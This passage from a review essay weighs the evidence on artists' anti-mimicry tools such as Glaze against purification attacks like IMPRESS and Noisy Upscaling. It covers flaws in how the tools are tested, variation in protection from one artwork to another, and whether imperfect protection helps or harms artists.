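The Glaze team ran Cao's code and raised three main objections in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, December 2023). First, the original tests concentrated on famous artists such as Monet and Van Gogh, whom the base model could already imitate. On works by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations still showed obvious flaws after cleaning. Second, genre scores ignore quality, since a very bad cubist picture is still recognisably cubist. Third, IMPRESS blurred unprotected pictures, removing some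 of their texture.

The objections to testing on famous artists and to using genre scores are both sound, although the Glaze team used a genre score in its first paper and didn't stop until October 2023. By that score, 96% of imitations of protected art failed in the Glaze team's test, compared with about 58% in Cao's test before any cleaning. The difference may be because Cao's version of Glaze was weaker than the real one, or because famous artists are harder to protect.

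The Glaze team's own evidence is a set of example pictures it selected, with no ratings or counts. These support the claim that IMPRESS sometimes fails on the work of living artists, but they don't show how often. The team found that IMPRESS did badly on smooth, realistic paintings, but later described art with flat colours as especially easy to attack with Noisy Upscaling. The vulnerable styles may therefore differ from one attack to another.

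In Hönig's study, human judges assessed the extended attack, IMPRESS++, on both quality and style. Against Glaze, the imitation made from protected art received 35.4% of the votes on quality with the attack, up from 22.2%, but its share on style slipped from 30.8% to 27.8%. By these votes, the attack made the pictures look better without making them more like the artist's work. A genre score could not have shown this pattern. Hönig's set-up differed from Cao's in several ways, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

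### Which measures to trust

Automatic measures of style often don't match human judgments. *StyleJudge* (2026) compared several with human ratings of 878 style-transfer results, in which a model repaints an existing picture in a new style. A standard texture-based measure showed no clear relation to the ratings, and CLIP similarity showed only a weak one. Even StyleJudge, a model built for this task, had a correlation below 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. Imitations made after fine-tuning may be easier or harder to judge, but testers shouldn't assume that a style score matches what people see.

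CLIP may also share biases with image generators, since many of them use it during training or to interpret prompts. Those biases, rather than faithful imitation of the style, may explain why CLIP seemed surprisingly good at naming the intended style of generated pictures in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025).

Measures of quality can contradict each other too. These are some of Ye's results for photographs of faces, averaged over four budgets. LIQE is a quality score learned from human ratings.

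| Photographs | FID (higher means stronger protection) | BRISQUE (higher means stronger protection) | LIQE (lower means stronger protection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 199.9 | 9.8 | 2.92 |
| AdvDM | 344.2 | 3.2 | 1.04 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 356.4 | 6.2 | 1.02 |
| MetaCloak | 381.3 | 10.5 | 1.19 |
| PhotoGuard | 362.6 | 19.9 | 1.99 |

AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth made the generated pictures better than no protection did according to BRISQUE, but much worse according to LIQE. PhotoGuard had the best BRISQUE score of all eight protections and the worst LIQE score. Ye and colleagues conclude that no protection is best on every measure or at every budget. They didn't test the protections against any cleaning or measure whether an imitation has an artist's style, so even a clear winner might not have been the best choice for an artist.

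Improving a tool on one measure can also make it worse on another. When Kang and colleagues chose protections by their predicted effect on picture quality, 95.7% of artworks passed the quality test but only 56.3% passed the style test.

Human judges are imperfect too. According to the Glaze paper, ordinary online workers often lack the expertise to judge a style, professional artists are expensive, and people's ratings vary widely. A reasonable compromise is to use automatic scores to screen many settings and human judges for the main result. Artists are best placed to judge whether a style is right, and potential customers to judge whether they would accept the copy. Showing two pictures side by side also helps, since Hönig et al. considered comparing them easier than deciding whether a single picture is a successful imitation.

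### When the winning votes also set the score

Even well-designed votes can mislead if testers use the same votes to choose the best attack and to measure its success. Suppose four attacks each remove a protection completely, so people comparing an attacked imitation with one from unprotected art are equally likely to pick either. Five people vote on each attack. The testers keep the attack with the most votes and report its share of those votes. Its true success rate is 50%, but the reported rate will usually be higher.

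Let $X$ be the number of votes for one attack. The chances of getting at most 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 votes are

$$\frac{1}{32},\quad \frac{6}{32},\quad \frac{16}{32},\quad \frac{26}{32},\quad \frac{31}{32}.$$

The best of four attacks gets at most $k$ votes only if all four do, and the chance of that is $P(X \le k)^4$. The expected number of votes for the best attack is therefore

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\left(1 - P(X \le k)^4\right) = 5 - (0.000 + 0.001 + 0.063 + 0.436 + 0.881) \approx 3.62.$$

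That is 72% of the five votes, so the protected art seems to produce better imitations than the unprotected art, although the difference is due only to chance. More votes reduce the error but don't remove it. The expected rate is 66% with ten votes per attack and still about 57% with 50.

This affects Hönig's best-of-four scores, which ranged from 51% to 62% on the separate questions. The four attacks weren't equally good, so the 72% figure doesn't apply directly, but luck must have raised the scores somewhat. So the scores don't show that a copyist who tries all four attacks does as well as one with unprotected art. The results for Noisy Upscaling alone are more reliable evidence, because nobody chose the best picture from several attacks each time.

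Real copyists make several pictures and keep the best, so a test may allow this. But copyists working from unprotected art can do the same. One remedy is to give the baseline four tries too, choose the best picture on each side in the same way, and compare the two. Another is to have one group of judges choose the best attack and a different group score it, which brings the expected rate in the example back to 50%. Using both is better when the pictures differ in quality, because new judges remove the luck in the votes but not the advantage of choosing from four pictures.

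The same error can make a protection look stronger than it is. If its developers try several settings on a test and report the best score from that same test, the score is partly due to luck.

### Results for each artist

A tool can score well on average and still fail to protect some artists. Kang and colleagues measured this on 300 artworks, from historical paintings to modern digital art. They applied six protections at nine strengths each and trained a separate model on every protected picture. The six included AdvDM, PhotoGuard and StyleGuard, but not Glaze or Mist.

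Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same artwork give somewhat different results. The researchers repeated the runs for 100 of the artworks. On average, scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between runs on the same artwork, and the variation between artworks was larger for every protection, strength and measure. Differences in the perturbation's visibility explained little of the variation between artworks. Two artworks with similar texture and similarly visible perturbations scored 0.95 and 0.02, so one was almost fully protected and the other hardly at all.

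Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. Detailed texture made protection harder. Artworks from the collection with the most flat designs and modern digital art were also harder to protect, which is a bad sign for working illustrators. These differences remained when the model was trained on several works by one artist. Hönig's team had suggested that the best-protected artists might be those whom the model imitates poorly even without protection. Kang's team found little support for this, since the artworks that the model learned least well were never the easiest to protect.

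### Predicting the result before publication

Because the difficulty depends largely on the artwork, a tool might be able to warn the artist in advance. Kang's team built one called PATINA, which applies a short trial protection to the artwork and measures how existing models respond, without training a new one. It then predicts the result of each protection at each strength and recommends the weakest that should be enough. Five raters helped define "enough" as the score at which about half of the imitations had lost the style or become unusable. Their cutoffs for the main style measure ranged from 0.35 to 0.60, and the researchers used the median, 0.40.

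At the same average visibility, the best single choice for all artworks left 17.8% of them below this threshold, while PATINA left 3.8%. Among the hardest quarter, PATINA reduced the share from 48.4% to 3.0%. Toolmakers could therefore fix some of this variation.

The forecasts were less reliable for individual artworks. When the researchers predicted each result from the finished protected picture, 12.8% of the artworks predicted to pass failed. That share was 19.2% when they used the average score for every artwork. It was still 9.5% when they trained a real model once, so even a full test needs more than one run.

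The improvement shrank once the copyist cleaned the pictures. After Noisy Upscaling, only 54% of artworks passed with the best single protection, even at a budget of 18/255, more than twice the common one. PATINA classified 48% of the artworks as likely to fail whatever the artist chose. A third of those passed, and about a quarter of the others failed. The score's definition doesn't mention upscaling the unprotected originals. If the researchers didn't upscale them, any style that the upscaler destroyed would count as protection, and the true pass rates would be lower.

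PATINA can give this warning only because its makers trained it on results after Noisy Upscaling. It can't predict the effect of an untried attack, and its scores are automatic, so an artist should treat a good forecast as a reason to run more tests, not as a guarantee.

### What a pass supports

A protection that passes all these tests has resisted the attacks that the testers tried, on the models and pictures they used. That is useful evidence, especially if the testers had the time and skill to do better than an ordinary copyist, but it is much weaker evidence about a model released next year. A fair report should give the date and the tool's version, and somebody should repeat the test when a new model comes into wide use or a stronger attack appears.

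**Checklist**

- Write down the attacker's aims, knowledge, resources and unprotected originals before testing.
- Use several training methods, prompts and base models, including a current one.
- Confirm that the protection works before attacking it.
- Try ordinary operations in sequence, then ready-made purifiers, then an attack designed for the tool.
- Plot success against the number of leaked pairs, and include an attacker who trains on the originals alone.
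- Give unprotected art the same cleaning, training and number of tries.
- Compare protections at equal visibility.
- Report the attacker's time, equipment, failed attempts and loss of quality.
- Have people judge style and quality separately, and check automatic scores against their answers.
- Choose the best attack with one set of votes and score it with another.
- Show the result for every artist and the variation between training runs.
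- Claim resistance only to the attacks tried.

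## Is an imperfect protection better than none?

No art protection is known to have passed a test that demanding, so artists have to decide whether to use a tool that somebody can probably defeat. Hönig and colleagues warn that such a tool can leave artists worse off than having none, because those who trust it may release work they would otherwise have kept back and so become easier to copy. But Glaze's makers think the tools are worth using even if someone eventually breaks them.

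### How a tool could harm the people who use it

The warning rests on four premises:

1. Artists believe the tool works.
2. Because they believe it, they publish more than they otherwise would.
3. Somebody later removes the protection and copies their style.
4. The tool also costs them image quality and time, whether or not anybody attacks it.

Tests have repeatedly shown that people can remove the protections, but nobody seems to have counted how often copyists remove them. The argument depends most on the premise about publishing more, which has the least evidence.

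Most artists in the Glaze survey thought the tool protected their style, and Shan and colleagues report that over 88% wanted to use it. But those artists were judging examples produced by Glaze's makers, before anyone had published an attack. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists. Of the 169 who had taken some action in response to AI art, 71% used Glaze. Two of Glaze's makers worked on this survey, and it recruited through artists' own networks, so Glaze users may be overrepresented.

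People may use a tool without trusting it. The same survey covered robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. Among artists who had never heard of it, 77% doubted that AI companies would obey it. Yet 75% of those who understood it after a short explanation said they would probably use it. Artists may see Glaze in the same way. Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what's next* describes a surge in requests for WebGlaze, the browser version, in June 2024, the month Hönig's team published their attack. The new users may not have heard of the attack, or they may have wanted whatever protection they could get. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, write that artists' acceptance and use of Glaze and Nightshade "remain understudied".

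### Do artists publish more because of the tools?

Most of the available evidence shows artists publishing less. Many respondents to Liu and Luo's survey had cut back on what they shared or posted smaller versions. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 artists in 2024. One had stopped posting altogether and now shared art only "person to person". The UK's Association of Photographers surveyed its members and found a 46% drop in publicly visible pictures on their websites, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The association thinks fear of scraping is the most likely reason, though only a fifth of its members responded.

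These figures don't refute the premise, because they don't show what the same people would have posted without a tool. In ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, storyboard artist Renato Roldan says he puts his work through Glaze before uploading it but still updates his portfolio less than he used to. Without Glaze, he might have updated it even less.

Upload counts don't settle the question either. Porres and Gomez-Villa (2024) found in *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* that uploads by established artists were falling on several art sites while uploads by newcomers rose. The way they grouped the artists could produce this pattern by itself, since some established artists always stop posting and newcomers start from zero. Competition from AI pictures is another possible cause. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd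 Out Human Creators?* that illustrators on the Japanese site Pixiv cut their uploads more when AI pictures flooded the subjects they drew, such as Pokémon.

None of these studies compares artists who use a tool with similar artists who don't. The WebGlaze queue would have allowed a good comparison. In 2024 many artists waited weeks or months for an invitation, so researchers could have checked whether those who were invited early posted more than those still waiting.

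That wait is also a drawback of the tool. Artists without a suitable Nvidia graphics card need WebGlaze. The makers also acknowledge that the changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Most artists in the Glaze survey accepted the visible changes, so these are probably a minor drawback for many people but a bigger one for, say, a cartoonist.

### The makers' reply

Hönig's paper warns that insecure tools can mislead artists, and asks for very strong evidence before people promote a tool widely. In their note on the paper's attack, the Glaze team take its message to be that nobody should release a protection that might later fail, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

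The team's main reply is that security tools can be useful without a guarantee. People run virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters even though all of them miss some threats. Artists are being harmed now, and a tool that works for a while can spare them some of that harm. The team believes most artists know that the contest between protections and attacks is continuing, and will update their tools and protect their pictures again when necessary. It thinks Hönig and his co-authors underestimate artists' resilience.

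Jiang's survey of 378 professional artists supports the claim about present harm. Of those surveyed, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income, and 75% said it had made their work or clients less secure. However, artists with strong objections to AI may have been more likely to respond. Much of this harm also comes from clients using AI pictures in general, and Glaze can reduce only the part that comes from copying an individual artist's style.

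Shawn Shan, the lead student on Glaze and Nightshade, argued to ABC News that the tools act as a deterrent, like firewalls, which people can bypass but which still "stop a good amount of these attacks". He considered regulation and strikes more important in the long run and described the tools, especially Nightshade, as leverage. The team also said that laws might restrain Microsoft or OpenAI but not a small developer in another country, for whom a protected picture could still cause trouble.

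Shan also called the tools "far from future-proof" and said artists shouldn't "blindly trust" them. The Glaze website also calls the tool "not a permanent solution" and warns that it may do little or nothing for styles that image generators already know. The makers hope it will help until laws catch up. By contrast, *Sanative Anti-AI Watermarking*, the home page of Sanative AI's protection service, invites visitors to "Protect all your images from AI generators". The false-security argument applies much more strongly to a promise like that.

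Heather Zheng, who co-leads the Chicago lab, says in Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) that she would also like the tools to show young people that "they have agency". That benefit could matter even if the protection is weak, but Hönig's team worries about a sense of control that comes from overestimating the tool.

### Why a picture isn't like tomorrow's mail

A downloaded picture keeps the protection it had when somebody downloaded it. A spam filter is different, because its makers can update it before the next day's mail arrives if spammers find a way past it. The picture is more like an encrypted message that an eavesdropper has recorded. A better cipher protects only later messages, so the eavesdropper can keep trying to break the old one.

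People also notice when a spam filter fails, because they see the spam. An artist may never find out that someone has trained a model on their work, so they may not know to stop relying on the tool.

Protecting pictures again helps against someone who later copies them from the artist's own page. How much it helps depends on how quickly the tool's makers respond to new attacks. Glaze's makers had promised a stronger update after version 2.1, and in November 2026 the current version was 2.2. On the project's home page, Shan and colleagues say that it supports newer graphics cards but don't mention added resistance to attacks.

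### Copyists who never adapt

The analogy works better for casual copyists. Somebody who downloads a portfolio, runs the usual training script and gets ugly pictures may choose another artist. In Hönig's tests, all three tools gave much more protection against a copyist who took no countermeasures than against one who used Noisy Upscaling. A tool that does little against a determined copyist can therefore still do a fair amount against a casual one.

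The extra work of removing a protection does little to deter someone who knows how. Cleaning 20 pictures with Noisy Upscaling takes at most 80 minutes of computer time. The greater obstacle is realising that the pictures are protected and finding out how to clean them.

However, one capable copyist can remove that obstacle for everyone else. Anyone could use the Reddit user's free model of Hollie Mengert's style, for example, to imitate her without handling her pictures. If 5% of copyists get around the protection and share their models, most of the copying could be done with those models.

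### A worked comparison

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two sides can reach different conclusions. Suppose an artist would publish 10 pictures without a tool, and each unprotected picture brings an expected loss of 100 from copying. Using the tool adds a loss of 5 per picture in quality and time. It stops all copyists except those who adapt. Let $a$ be the share of the expected loss from copying that is caused by people who adapt, including through models they have shared.

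For each of the 10 pictures, the tool then saves $100(1-a)$ and costs 5. The artist also publishes $m$ extra pictures because of the tool. Each earns 40 in new business, which wasn't enough to justify publishing it unprotected, and brings a remaining loss of $100a$ plus the cost of 5. The total gain from having the tool is

$$G = 10\,(95 - 100a) + m\,(35 - 100a).$$

| Share of loss from copyists who adapt | No extra pictures | 10 extra pictures | 30 extra pictures |
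|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +850 | +1,100 | +1,600 |
| 50% | +450 | +300 | 0 |
| 90% | +50 | −500 | −1,600 |

If the artist publishes nothing extra, the tool is worth using unless adaptive copyists cause more than 95% of the loss. That limit falls to 65% with 10 extra pictures and to 50% with 30. Publishing more helps when few copyists adapt, because artists post work online to find clients. Once $a$ exceeds 35%, each extra picture loses the artist money.

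The assumption that the tool stops every casual copyist is generous. If the tool prevents only 70% of the loss they cause, then at $a = 50\%$ the gain with no extra pictures falls from 450 to 300. With 10 extra pictures the gain is zero, and with 30 the artist loses 600.

The loss also doesn't really rise in proportion to the number of pictures, because a copyist needs only about 20. An artist who already has that many unprotected works online may gain very little from protecting new ones.

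In this example, the large losses come from publishing too much. An artist who knew the true value of $a$ would publish no extra pictures when it was high, and could lose at most the small cost of using the tool. The false-security argument is therefore a better reason to describe the tools accurately than to withdraw them. Accurate advice is still hard to give, because nobody knows $a$, and it can rise after a picture goes online.

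### What honest advice would contain

Hanna Foerster, who led the work on LightShed, says in the University of Cambridge's account of it, "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk". Besides admitting that the tool is imperfect, a useful warning would list the attacks known to work on the current version, the image generators the makers have tested, and the styles hardest to protect. It would also state that updating the tool doesn't protect copies somebody has already saved.

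The calculation suggests that a cautious artist would decide what to publish as if the tool didn't exist, then use it if the visible change is acceptable. This keeps the artist in the "no extra pictures" column, where the gain is positive in every row. The drawback when few copyists adapt is that the artist gives up the business that extra pictures would have brought. An artist who badly needs new clients might reasonably take more risk, as long as they know they are taking it.

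### Measures that don't depend on perturbations

The surest protection is to keep work offline, but then potential clients can't find it. Posting smaller versions is a compromise, but people who fine-tune Stable Diffusion usually shrink pictures to between 512 and 1,024 pixels a side anyway, so a version small enough to hinder them may be too small to impress a client.

Robots.txt is free and leaves the artwork unchanged. When Liu and colleagues tested it on their own websites, the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used to collect training data obeyed it, while ByteDance's did not. Many artists can't edit the file because the company that hosts their website controls it. Squarespace offered a setting to turn away AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists' sites it hosted used it. Hosts and network companies can provide stronger protection by blocking crawlers outright, but the blocking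 services the team tested missed some crawlers and couldn't stop Google or Meta from using pages for training.

These measures work against large-scale automated collection. They don't stop a person from opening a portfolio and saving 20 pictures by hand, which is the kind of copying Glaze was designed to counter. An artist worried about both threats has a reason to use these measures together with Glaze.

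Companies that run image generators can refuse requests to imitate particular people. According to the University of Cambridge, OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would block some requests for pictures in the style of living artists. Such a rule protects artists who have never used a protective tool, but it has no effect on an open model that someone runs on their own computer. The law may not help much either, because copyright protects particular works, not an artist's style. It may do more about the copying of pictures for training, which is an issue in the lawsuit that the painter Karla Ortiz and two other artists brought against Stability AI and other companies in 2023.

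Artists can also try to make imitations less commercially useful. Some in Jiang's survey choose clients who want human work, and one records the making of most pieces to prove that no AI was involved. Zhao's team in Chicago is working on a cryptographic way to prove that a person made a picture. Such proof doesn't stop anyone from training a model, but it can help an artist keep clients who care who made the work.
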